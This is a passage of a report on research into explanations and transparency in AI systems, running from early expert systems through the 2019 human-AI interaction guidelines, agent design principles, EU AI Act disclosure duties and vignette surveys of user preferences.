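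XPLAIN could therefore answer the first two kinds of question from the 1979 trials, but it didn't address confusion about what a term meant. Swartout judged its explanations superior after comparing them with the old advisor's. The comparison shows that XPLAIN gave the missing reasons, but not that physicians made better decisions with them. A person still had to supply the facts and principles, and if the domain model contained a wrong causal claim, XPLAIN would give a clear justification for a bad dose.

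### What the first user studies measured

Researchers built many explanation facilities before they studied their users systematically. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that the need for explanations in these systems had been taken for granted since MYCIN, without a theory of why anyone would use them.

One of the first experiments to compare types of explanation supported Clancey and Swartout's emphasis on reasons. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system offered three types of explanation. For the tetracycline rule, they would look roughly like this:

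| Type | What it gives the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The steps that led to the conclusion | The patient is six, and the rule excludes patients under eight |
| Justification | The knowledge that supports those steps | The drug discolours developing teeth |
| Strategy | The overall plan for solving the problem | Rule out unsafe drugs first, then compare the rest |

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justification changed their attitudes most. Yet systems most often provided traces. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, attribute this to convenience, since a system can generate a trace as a by-product of reaching its conclusion.

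The experiment measured changes in belief, so it can't show whether the auditors became better at telling good conclusions from bad ones. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would also do the most harm in those fields, because users have little else to check the conclusion against.

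In their own experiment, Gönül and his co-authors gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast and an explanation, and asked for a final forecast. All the students saw the same forecasts, but the explanations varied in length and in how confident they sounded. The researchers interpreted smaller changes to the forecast as greater acceptance. Long and confident explanations led students to accept more of the suggested ranges for the next value, although neither the length nor the tone made those ranges more accurate.

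Professionals using a working system responded similarly. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency specialists were given a complex judgment task. They followed the system's recommendations more often when it offered explanations. Among the senior specialists, those who used explanations of the recommendation itself were more likely to follow it. However, *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) found that experts were more critical than novices and harder for a system to persuade. The two results are compatible, because experts may be harder to persuade in general but still respond to a reason they find convincing.

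### When people ask for an explanation

Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and identified three circumstances in which explanations matter to users. People want an explanation when the system's output conflicts with what they expected, when they are trying to learn, and when they lack a particular piece of knowledge that they need to take part in solving the problem.

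These circumstances call for different explanations. If Maria's assistant proposes a meeting on a public holiday, she wants to know where that date came from. A new colleague who is learning how the assistant works needs a more general account, and probably only for the first few weeks. For most proposals Maria sees, none of the three circumstances applies, and she may reasonably ignore any explanation.

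Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people won't use an explanation if it takes too much work to get. They recommended explanations that address the case at hand and that appear automatically where this isn't intrusive, or are otherwise available through a link. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation that compared automatic explanations with optional ones, found differences that suggest even a single keystroke can affect whether a user looks at an explanation. A low rate of opening explanations in usage logs could therefore mean that people don't need them or that the button is slightly inconvenient.

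Gregor and Benbasat also drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the data offered for it, the principle that connects the two, and the support for that principle. MYCIN's tetracycline rule supplied the first three, but Clancey found that it left out the support, which was that the drug discolours teeth. Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations with adequate support to be more persuasive and to increase trust, agreement and satisfaction. They also reported that well-designed explanations had improved performance and learning, which is stronger evidence of benefit than agreement is.

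### Explanations for film recommendations

By the late 1990s, many people were getting advice from recommender systems, which suggest products or films. MovieLens, a research website at the University of Minnesota, relied on collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much someone will like a film. The system had no rules about films that it could show users as an explanation. An exact account of a prediction would be a list of strangers, their similarity scores and a weighted average of their ratings.

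Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, tested how much to tell users about why a film was recommended. They showed 78 MovieLens users 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation display, and asked them to rate, from one to seven, how likely they would be to see each film. The display that did best was a simple bar chart showing how many similar users had rated the film good, middling or bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the person's past ratings also did well, although it gave no reason for the particular recommendation. Some of the more complicated displays did worse than giving no explanation.

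The result is useful to designers because it shows that more detail can make people less willing to accept a recommendation. However, the participants rated their interest before seeing any film, so the scores don't measure whether a display helped them find films they enjoyed. A bar chart that makes every film look appealing would score well on this measure. Herlocker and his colleagues tested in a second experiment whether explanations improved people's choices, but the results were inconclusive.

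Research on shopping advice had a similar focus. In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) proposed using explanations to strengthen consumers' initial trust in online recommenders and measured the effect. A shop benefits from this trust even when it is unwarranted.

### Intelligibility in context-aware computing

Context-aware systems use sensors and other data to adapt to a person's situation, for example by silencing a phone in a meeting. Such a system may act on information that its user didn't know it was collecting. MYCIN's users rarely faced this problem, because the physician started the consultation and typed in the facts.

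Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, argued that context-aware systems can't reliably infer what people intend, because sensors can't detect much of what matters in a social situation. A phone may detect five people in a room but be unable to tell a meeting from a birthday party. They therefore asked for intelligibility, meaning that a system should show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. Their term accountability also covered people, so that when a system shares information about someone or acts on their behalf, the others involved should be able to see who is responsible.

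Bellotti and Edwards's advice about control resembles Horvitz's theory without its utility calculations. If there is slight doubt about what the user wants, the system should act but give the user an easy way to correct it. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should present the choices. They supported these principles with argument and examples rather than a user study.

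Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, tested what intelligibility does for users' understanding. They compared answers to four questions. Suppose Maria's assistant followed the one readable rule from the start of this report, to propose a meeting if a message contains a weekday and a time:

| Type | Maria's question | Answer from the rule |
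|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did it propose a meeting? | The message contains "Thursday" and "noon" |
| Why not | Why did it ignore the next message? | That message names a day but no time |
| How to | What would make it propose a meeting? | Any message with a weekday and a time |
| What if | What if Daniel had left out "noon"? | It would have made no proposal |

More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's behaviour, with one type of explanation or none, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. "Why not" explanations led to less understanding than "why" explanations, though participants who received them still performed adequately. The other two types helped less.

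This experiment came closer to measuring the quality of a mental model than the earlier studies of acceptance, because its questions had right answers. But a person can understand a system and still use it badly, and the participants had no task of their own that the system could help or harm. The four question types stayed in use after the experiment, and later researchers built a longer question bank for interviews with designers.

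### When the model has no readable rule

All the expert systems described here could base an explanation on something a person had written. That changed as designers came to rely on models that learn from data. MYCIN could answer "why not" by finding the condition that had failed, but a neural network has no list of conditions. Suppose the assistant in the example of Daniel's message enters a meeting unasked only if its probability is at least 0.77. The probability is 0.80 for "Maybe lunch Thursday noon" but only 0.60 for "Maybe lunch Thursday", so the assistant asks first when "noon" is missing. One answer to "why didn't it act?" is that adding "noon" would have taken the message over the threshold. Other additions might have done the same, and someone has to choose which to show Maria.

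A learned model also lacks the design rationale that XPLAIN preserved. Swartout could recover the reason for a lower dose because the automatic programmer had followed a stated principle. Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce errors on the examples, and even a complete record of those adjustments would not include a reason such as "digitalis is more dangerous when potassium is low". Researchers can look for a medical reason afterwards, but they have to test whether the model relied on it.

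The early user studies offer limited guidance on these newer explanations. An auditor who rejected a trace could dispute a particular rule that had contributed to the conclusion. A post hoc explanation of a neural network may not identify what contributed to its output. This is also a problem for explanatory debugging interfaces, which let people inspect and correct a model, because a correction is useful only if it changes what the model relied on.

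## Guidelines drawn from the literature and checked by expert inspection

By the late 2010s, learned models chose the route in a navigation app, the order of posts on a social network and the next word on a phone keyboard. Designers of these features could draw on two decades of advice, including Horvitz's principles, but it was hard to find. Researchers had published it at separate conferences on robots, search, recommender systems and ubiquitous computing, often as a suggestion at the end of a paper on another topic. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed this advice into 18 short rules and checked them against popular products.

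Most of the team, which included Horvitz, worked at Microsoft. They pointed out that AI products can easily break established usability rules. For example, an interface should behave consistently, but a keyboard may suggest different words after a model update, and a search engine may give two people different results for the same query. Designers should also prevent errors, but they cannot prevent all of them when a model works with probabilities.

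### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

The team gathered 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and scholarly papers, and three members sorted them into 35 concepts. The team then cut the list to 20 by discarding concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), not specific to AI ("display output effectively") or tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human").

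Eleven team members then spent an hour looking for places where AI products followed or broke these 20 rules. They adapted the method from heuristic evaluation, but used it mainly to find faults in the list of rules rather than in the interfaces. The team inspected 13 products and features, including email filters, photo organisers and a shopping site, and revised the rules that caused problems.

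Some rules could not be observed in a product's interface. The team dropped "Be especially conservative in the beginning" because no one could find an example of it on a screen, though it may be good advice for someone building a model. The team also decided that telling users when to take control and falling back to a human were both cases of a broader rule about doing less when in doubt. They banned conjunctions because a product can follow one half of a rule and break the other, so a rule about invoking, correcting and dismissing a service became three. After these changes there were 18 rules, each with a short instruction that starts with a verb and one sentence of clarification.

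Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper. The team deliberately left out his central principle, that a system should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before it acts, because it governs a decision inside the model and they wanted rules that an inspector could check by looking at the interface. A designer who follows the guidelines will make it easy for Maria to dismiss an unwanted meeting proposal, but won't find a rule for how probable a meeting should be before the assistant proposes one.

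### What the transparency rules ask for

Five of the guidelines ask designers to give users information about the system. In Maria's assistant they might produce messages like these:

| Guideline | Wording | Possible message to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make clear what the system can do | I find dates in English messages and check them against your calendar |
| 2 | Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | About one proposal in five is wrong |
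| 11 | Make clear why the system did what it did | The message mentions "lunch" and "Thursday" |
| 16 | Convey the consequences of user actions | If you dismiss this, you will see fewer lunch proposals |
| 18 | Notify users about changes | The assistant can now read messages in Spanish |

Guidelines 1 and 2 began as a single recommendation to set appropriate expectations, and both apply mainly when someone first uses a product. An activity tracker followed Guideline 1 by listing everything it measured, such as steps, distance and calories, and explaining how it measured them. A photo organiser broke this guideline by sorting pictures into categories without showing the full list, so users couldn't know what they could search for.

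The wording of Guideline 2 is stricter than its examples. Under its clarifying sentence, designers should help users understand how often the system may make mistakes. But the accompanying example is a music service that introduces songs with "we think you'll like", which admits doubt without giving any idea of the error rate. One inspector judged that an email product had applied the guideline by calling its filter "magic", because the makers evidently couldn't explain the filter exactly and it might therefore do unexpected things. Another inspector was stricter and marked down a navigation app for giving arrival times with no indication of their accuracy. On the lenient reading, Maria's assistant could satisfy the guideline by adding "maybe" to every proposal, and she would still not know that one in five is wrong.

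Guideline 11 requires only that users can get an explanation, so a link is enough. A shop with a "Why recommended" link followed the guideline, and so did a navigation app that labelled its route as the fastest. The guideline doesn't require the explanation to be faithful, and an inspector would have no way to check, because the label would look the same on the screen if the app had chosen the route for some other reason.

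Guideline 16 is about how a user's actions change what the system does later. One music service applied it by showing a pop-up after each "like" to tell users that more songs of that kind would follow. On one social network, an inspector could unfollow people but couldn't tell how this affected the feed. All the published examples concern effects inside the product. Maria also needs to know that accepting a proposal immediately sends Daniel an invitation, and the guideline fits this kind of consequence less well.

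Guideline 18 is to tell users when the system adds or updates capabilities. Otherwise, people keep using an old mental model after the system has changed. If an update fixes the assistant's trouble with "next Friday" and no one tells Maria, she may go on rejecting correct proposals for months. Inspectors complained that social networks and search engines changed their ranking without notice.

No guideline recommends showing how confident the system is about a particular output. The closest is Guideline 10, which recommends that a system offer choices or do less when it is uncertain about the user's goal, as LookOut did.

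### What 49 practitioners found

For the main test, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners, including 11 interns from universities, through mailing lists at a large software company. The test covered 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as navigation, email, web search and voice assistants, and each participant inspected one feature of one product. For every guideline, participants said whether it was relevant to the feature, gave examples of the feature following or breaking it, and rated each example on a five-point scale. After cleaning the data, the team had 785 examples.

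| Rating | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline applied | 313 | 40% |
| Guideline violated | 277 | 35% |
| Neutral | 89 | 11% |
| Does not apply | 106 | 14% |

The team treated both applications and violations of a guideline as evidence that it was relevant. By this standard, every guideline was relevant in every category except Guideline 10 in social networks and Guideline 14, on adapting cautiously, in activity trackers. No one found an example in either case, and some inspectors said these two guidelines were hard to judge in a single session.

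Two features of the study may have made the guidelines look more relevant than they are. Participants earned $50 to $70, depending on how many examples they documented with screenshots, so they had a reason to keep looking. The team also removed 73 "does not apply" answers from people who meant only that they hadn't found an example, and recoded 20 others as violations. Both changes are reasonable, since failing to find an explanation is different from thinking that none is needed, but they nearly halved the number of "does not apply" answers.

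Among the transparency guidelines, products did well on Guideline 1 (make clear what the system can do) and badly on Guidelines 2 (how well it can do it) and 11 (why it did what it did). Guideline 11 had one of the highest numbers of violations and one of the lowest numbers of "does not apply" answers, so inspectors could imagine a useful explanation for most features but often couldn't get one. Some products gave no explanation. Others gave too little, such as a navigation app that labeled its route "best" without giving the criterion, or an email filter that listed the factors it used without showing whether they had equal weight.

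Inspectors also confused the transparency guidelines with one another. They mixed up Guideline 1 ("Make capabilities clear") with Guideline 2 ("Set expectations of quality") in five cases and with Guideline 11 ("Make explanations of behavior available") in eight. The team replaced these original wordings with parallel ones built on "what", "how well" and "why", and asked 11 experienced practitioners from the same company to compare the old and new versions. The reviewers preferred the new version for eight of the nine guidelines that had changed. Ten of them agreed that Guidelines 1 and 2 meant different things, but five still found the two hard to tell apart. A product team could make the same mistake and assume that a list of features also informs users about reliability.

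### What an inspection can establish

These results support the claims that practitioners can find examples of the guidelines in many kinds of product and that they mostly understand the wording. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* now presents the guidelines as evidence-based best practices, with a library of examples and a workbook for planning a product. The evidence doesn't measure whether users do better when a product follows the guidelines.

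Adding a line of reasons to the panel led to fewer correct outcomes for Maria. An inspector would still have recorded that the panel without reasons violated Guideline 11 and that the panel with reasons applied it.

A count of violations also doesn't measure how much users miss the information. Amershi and colleagues cite earlier work by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, who found that explanations may matter less where mistakes have minor consequences, as with search or recommendations for music and films. Yet an inspector recorded a violation when a music service didn't explain why it recommended a song. A listener can skip a bad song in a second, so explaining that recommendation probably deserves less of a designer's time than explaining a drug dose. Amershi and colleagues also note that a company may have good reasons to withhold an explanation. If search engines explained their rankings in detail,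 website owners could use the explanation to push their pages up the results.

The outcome also depends on the inspector. One participant saw no social bias in a voice assistant, while another pointed out that its default female voice reinforced the stereotype of a female secretary. Such disagreement was most common for the guidelines on social norms and bias, but the lenient and strict readings of Guideline 2 suggest that it also affects the transparency guidelines.

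Amershi and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They expected that voice products and risky fields such as surgery and finance would need their own guidelines, and that some guidelines would conflict. For instance, a product that keeps learning from its user through a complex model may be unable to show the user what effect their next click will have. Later work, including survey experiments by Li and colleagues, examined whether people prefer products that follow the guidelines.

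### Guidance from Google, Apple and IBM

Other companies also published guidance. Google's People + AI Research group released its People + AI Guidebook in 2019, and researchers later interviewed practitioners about how they use it. Apple covers machine learning in its Human Interface Guidelines, the manual for developers who build apps for its devices. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) at IBM wrote *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* for products that produce text, images or code. They developed six principles from a literature review and feedback from designers, checked them against existing products and used them in designing two applications.

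The three sets agree that users should know what a system can and can't do. They differ more on confidence and reasons.

| | Google | Apple | Weisz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities and limits | What the product can and can't do, starting with the first use | Limits that affect how people use a feature | Strengths and limits, and the fact that one request can give varied results |
| Confidence | Shown if it helps people decide | Everyday terms, with numbers where people expect them | Warnings about uncertain or flawed output |
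| Reasons | Data sources and partial explanations | A short statement of what a result is based on | The source material behind an output |

Google's guidebook recommends testing confidence displays before using them. A percentage that helps an expert can mislead a beginner, so the guidebook suggests alternatives such as a few broad levels of confidence or a list of the next most likely answers. For Maria, "0.80" could become "probably Thursday" or a choice between Thursday and Friday. Apple gives similar advice and recommends figures only in settings where people are used to them, such as weather forecasts. Both go further than the 2019 guidelines, which recommend only that designers state the general error rate.

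Google and Apple both accept incomplete explanations of why a system produced a result. Google's guidebook recommends leaving out parts that are unknown, too complex or of no use to the person. Apple calls a brief statement of the basis for a result, such as "because you read mysteries", an "attribution", and warns against making it too specific or too general. Neither approach would show Maria how much each word counted. A partial explanation is sensible for a small panel on a screen, but it can omit the factor that mattered most.

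Unlike a classifier, which gives Daniel's message one probability, a language model asked to draft a reply may write something different each time. Weisz and colleagues therefore want users to know in advance that results will vary. They also interpret "why" largely as a question about sources, which suits a system that summarises documents because readers can open the sources and check them. They also recommend friction, which means slowing people down at important decisions so that they examine the output. Friction is meant to counter overreliance without depending on people reading an explanation.

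### Principles for agents

The products in the 2019 study mostly did one thing at a time, such as suggesting a song, whereas an agent may book a flight, write to a hotel and change a calendar before anyone looks at the result. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 principles for agents, using the same four stages as the 2019 guidelines: at the start, during interaction, over time and when things go wrong.

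They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing research, for papers published since 2019. A paper qualified if its title contained both "agent" and "design", or the term "human-agent". The search returned 216 records. They removed papers that lacked users, lacked evidence or were off topic, which left 106. They drew 15 candidate principles from these, tried them out on existing agents, and dropped one because it concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour.

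Two of the principles deal most directly with transparency. One is to tell users about an agent's purpose, abilities and limits before they first use it, which combines Guideline 1 with part of Guideline 2. The other is to show users the agent's reasoning and intentions, in as much depth as suits the complexity of the task and the user's expertise. Zhu and colleagues argue that too much explanation wastes time and too little erodes trust. The 2019 guidelines did not cover intentions. Guideline 11 covers explaining an action after the fact, but a person supervising an agent also needs to know what it is about to do.

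If Maria's assistant fits the depth of its explanations to the task and the user, it might show her a one-line proposal for a Thursday lunch. When she asks it to arrange a three-day visit for a client, it would show the plan step by step and mark the points where it will spend money or write to someone. It would show a new employee more of the reasoning behind each step than it shows Maria.

The evidence for this principle is uneven. Zhu and colleagues cite one study which found that explanations of an agent's behaviour improved people's performance, most of all in complex systems, and another which found that presenting a plan in a structured way improved understanding. These studies support the part of the principle about complexity better than the part about expertise. Zhu and colleagues also cite a negotiation study in which an agent that exchanged information implicitly got better results,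 but people understood it less. They take this as a sign that more information isn't always better. The study at least shows that task success can increase while understanding decreases, so a designer has to decide which of the two an explanation should improve.

Another principle is that an agent should be predictable. People can adapt to an agent that makes the same mistake every time, but random errors stop them from forming a useful mental model. Zhu and colleagues therefore rank consistent behaviour above accuracy, which agrees with the experiments on faulty automation that Lee and See reviewed. This goes too far as a general rule, because an error in a payment matters even if it is consistent. But it does suggest that users should be told about a known weakness, such as trouble with "next Friday".

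The search by title words probably missed many relevant papers. Many researchers call their systems chatbots, assistants or copilots, and a study of explanations may have neither "agent" nor "design" in its title. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* would not have matched. The researchers searched only for papers from 2019 onwards because they assumed that the earlier guidelines already covered older work, although Amershi and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete. The search also favoured certain subjects. Of the 106 papers, 14 were about negotiation and only four were about customer service, where many people first use an agent.

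Many of the older studies also tested scripted agents in one narrow area. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles describe the relationship between a person and an agent, which doesn't depend on the technology. This is convincing for advice such as stating limits in advance, but less so for explanations. A scripted agent can report the rule it followed, whereas a language model may describe its reasoning wrongly.

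Like the 2019 team, the researchers used their principles to inspect products. Three of the researchers spent about an hour and a half on each of nine products, first as new users and then as returning ones. They rated each principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at 1.14. Character.ai, which offers companions to talk to, had the lowest of those they discuss, at −0.36, and the mental health agent Ash scored −0.20. Products generally did better during an interaction than over a longer period, and the principle about preventing unhealthy dependency received the lowest score, −1.22. In sensitive areas such as companionship and finance, making intentions visible was among the principles that products broke most often.

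A single evaluator gave each score in the published chart, and the evaluators had helped write the principles. The averages also weight all applicable principles equally, so a high score for a warm manner could offset a low score for revealing intentions. The ratings are more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest turning the principles into tests, for example by checking whether a user can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect an agent's actions. Such tests would give clearer results than ratings, but they would still not measure how people use the controls a product gives them.

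### When disclosure is a legal duty

Neither the 2019 guidelines nor the 14 principles for agents include a rule that a system should tell people it is a machine. The 2019 team considered one but dropped it as too specific. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

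The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. Providers of systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but this extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI.

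The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. The duty covers AI systems intended for direct two-way exchanges with people. These include chatbots, voice assistants and many agents, but not recommender systems, spam filters, autocomplete, simple route planners or search that doesn't generate or modify content.

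These exclusions help explain the decision in 2019. Seven of the ten product categories in that study closely resemble systems that the Commission puts out of scope: shopping and music recommendations, social feeds, email filters, autocomplete, route planning and web search. Only voice assistants clearly fall within the duty. A rule requiring products to disclose that they are AI had little relevance to most AI products of the time, but became important as more products began to hold conversations.

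Under the Commission's guidelines, a plain statement at the start, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with AI. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or saying generally that a website uses AI. Saying only that a system "uses LLMs" also fails, because it doesn't tell people what that means for them. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions, but warns that people stop noticing notices they see too often.

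The exception for obvious cases should apply only when an average member of the expected audience would have almost no doubt. This judgement should take account of children, older people and people with disabilities who may use the system. The exception covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but not a chatbot on a public helpdesk.

The Commission says an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It should also remind the person who gave it the task that it is artificial at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. If Maria's assistant writes to Daniel by itself to move the lunch, the message should tell him that an AI wrote it and that it acts for Maria. If the assistant only drafts the message and Maria properly reviews and sends it, the duty doesn't apply, because Daniel is dealing with Maria. Providers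 often can't know whom an agent will contact, so they should build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

The stated purpose is to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, but a notice of this kind can do only part of that. It may lower Daniel's trust in all the assistant's messages, but it can't help him notice the one with the wrong date because it is the same on every message. Article 50(1) also requires less than Guideline 1 of the 2019 guidelines, since a system can comply without telling anyone what it can do.

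The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Their formal adoption also lagged behind the law. The European Commission wrote in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the text would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers 22 translations and describes the guidelines as adopted, but gives no date for the formal adoption.

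### Duties to explain high-risk systems

The Act deals with explanation in separate articles, which cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear (wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose and level of accuracy, so Guidelines 1 and 2 are close to a legal requirement for these systems. The information goes to the deployer, so a bank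 would learn how accurate its credit-scoring system is, but Article 13 doesn't require the provider to tell applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions the deployer bases on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording may allow an explanation that never describes how the model arrived at its output. A bank could perhaps tell an applicant that a score counted heavily and that existing debts were the main concern, without showing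 that the model had given those debts much weight.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 is outside the chapter with the high-risk requirements, and most of the Act began to apply in August 2026. However, the right applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the requirements for those systems don't start until December 2027. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan before then may find it hard to claim an explanation under the Act.

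## Experiments on following or breaking a guideline

An inspector can check whether a product gives reasons, but not whether its users want them or do better with them. Researchers have studied these questions in two ways. Some asked people to judge a written description of a product, which takes few resources and lets the researcher change one feature at a time. Others gave people a working system, and some of these researchers also recorded what people did with its output.

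### Eighteen surveys about fictional products

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate vignette study for each of the 18 guidelines from 2019. Two of the four researchers had also helped write the guidelines. The team thought earlier research had shown that the guidelines work, and wanted to know how much each one affects what people think of a product.

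The team recruited 1,300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, one of which followed a guideline while the other broke it. All the products were office software or search engines. The team thought a music recommender would matter too little for people to notice a difference, and a medical system would need expert judges.

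Every description had three parts. For Guideline 1, on making clear what the system can do, the first part introduced a slide editor with a feature that coaches people as they rehearse a talk. The second part described the feature's introductory message. In one product, the message listed what the feature would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while in the other it was only "We will help you improve your presentation style."

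The third part described several weeks of use. Some participants read that both products sometimes made mistakes but worked well most of the time. The rest read that both sometimes made mistakes and sometimes worked well. Each participant compared a product that followed the guideline with one that broke it, but read about only one level of performance.

After each description, participants rated the product on 13 seven-point scales covering feelings such as control and uncertainty, several aspects of trust, and the product's quality. They then saw both descriptions side by side, explained how the products differed, and chose the one they would rather use. Of the 1,043 participants who passed an attention check in the 16 surveys that worked as planned, 904 (87%) chose the product that followed the guideline.

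### Results for the transparency guidelines

Three of the five transparency guidelines produced usable results.

| Guideline | Product that followed it | Product that broke it | Chose the product that followed it | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what the system can do) | Listed what the speaking coach comments on | Made a general promise | 55 of 64 | Three small effects, none statistically significant |
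| 11 (why it did what it did) | Offered an explanation of suggested charts | Offered none | 64 of 65 | Medium for trust, reliability and perceived performance |
| 18 (notify users about changes) | Announced a change in how it sorted email | Made the change silently | 61 of 68 | Small for several ratings, including security and control |

Li and colleagues measured effects with generalized eta squared, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from following or breaking the guideline. They called a value of 0.02 small, 0.13 medium and 0.26 large. For two products with equal numbers of ratings, the value is roughly

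(d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²)

where d is the difference between the average ratings and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around each average. Guideline 11 had an effect of 0.14 on trust. If s were 1.3 points, this would mean a difference of about one point on the seven-point scale. An effect of 0.02 would mean a little under 0.4 points.

The results for Guideline 1 depended on which question researchers asked. Most people chose the coach with the specific description, but their ratings of the two products barely differed. They gave the ratings after reading one description at a time but chose with both on the screen, where even a slight advantage could decide the choice. A customer who installs a single product is in a situation closer to the rating task.

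Nineteen participants said they preferred the specific coach because it told them how it worked. Another twelve thought it would give more detailed feedback, although Li and colleagues had meant the two coaches to have the same abilities. A clear list of functions can therefore raise expectations as well as correct them, and the researchers recommend pairing it with information about how well the system performs.

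For Guideline 11, the product recommended charts in a spreadsheet. Participants said an explanation would help them understand a recommendation and check it for errors. But the description only mentioned that an explanation was available, without giving one. That alone increased trust and made the product seem to perform better. Li and colleagues found this as concerning as encouraging, because users might trust a system for offering an explanation that tells them nothing. In the invented figures for Maria's panel, a line of reasons led her to accept more wrong proposals, which shows how such trust could do harm.

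### Two surveys that failed

The surveys for Guidelines 2 and 16 failed their manipulation checks, which test whether participants noticed the difference the researchers intended. For Guideline 2, on how well the system works, one slide editor introduced its suggestions with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like." Of 60 participants, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart. Another 20 spotted the changed word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product might perform.

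The published example for Guideline 2 is a music service that uses the phrase "we think you'll like", but at least 42 of the 60 participants learned nothing about reliability from a similar hint. This supports the stricter reading of the guideline, under which Maria's assistant should tell her that one proposal in five is wrong.

For Guideline 16, on the consequences of user actions, one product displayed a message when someone clicked "like" or "dislike", while the other only changed the button's colour. Most participants saw the colour change as feedback too, so both products seemed to follow the guideline. Seventeen of the 62 preferred the colour change and disliked the message. One suggested showing the message the first time and only the colour change after that.

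The team had tested the descriptions beforehand with five people per version and missed both problems. Their rating-scale checks were also misleading. In the survey on social bias, only 23 of 68 participants passed the rating-scale check, which used the guideline's academic wording, but 66 described the difference correctly in their own words. The team dropped the scale checks and relied on the written answers.

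### Why some people chose the product that broke the rule

Only nine people preferred the speaking coach with the vague description, and three of them didn't want a product to record them. The detailed description may have reminded these three that the coach had to listen. If so, the disclosure served its purpose, even though it made the product less attractive.

Participants were most evenly divided on Guideline 4, which concerns showing relevant information. One document editor defined acronyms as the user's workplace used them, and the other always gave a standard list from a dictionary. Of 66 participants, 26 preferred the standard list. Eleven of these thought the tailored version would hide other possible meanings, six worried about trust or errors, and four objected over privacy.

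Some people also inferred reliability from tone. In the survey on social norms, one writing assistant began its suggestions with "Consider using" and the other with "You made a mistake." Eighteen of 69 participants preferred the blunt one, and some of them took its bluntness as a sign of confidence. One said the tone made them trust the product more than themselves. They had no basis for inferring reliability, because the descriptions gave the same information about accuracy for both products.

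One participant in the survey on Guideline 17, which covers settings that control the whole system, preferred an email program without a setting for marking important contacts. They expected the simpler program to fail, so they would watch it more closely. In a tally of preferences alone, this answer would count against the guideline, but the comment raises a reasonable concern that a reassuring feature may make people less careful.

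### Whether transparency makes up for errors

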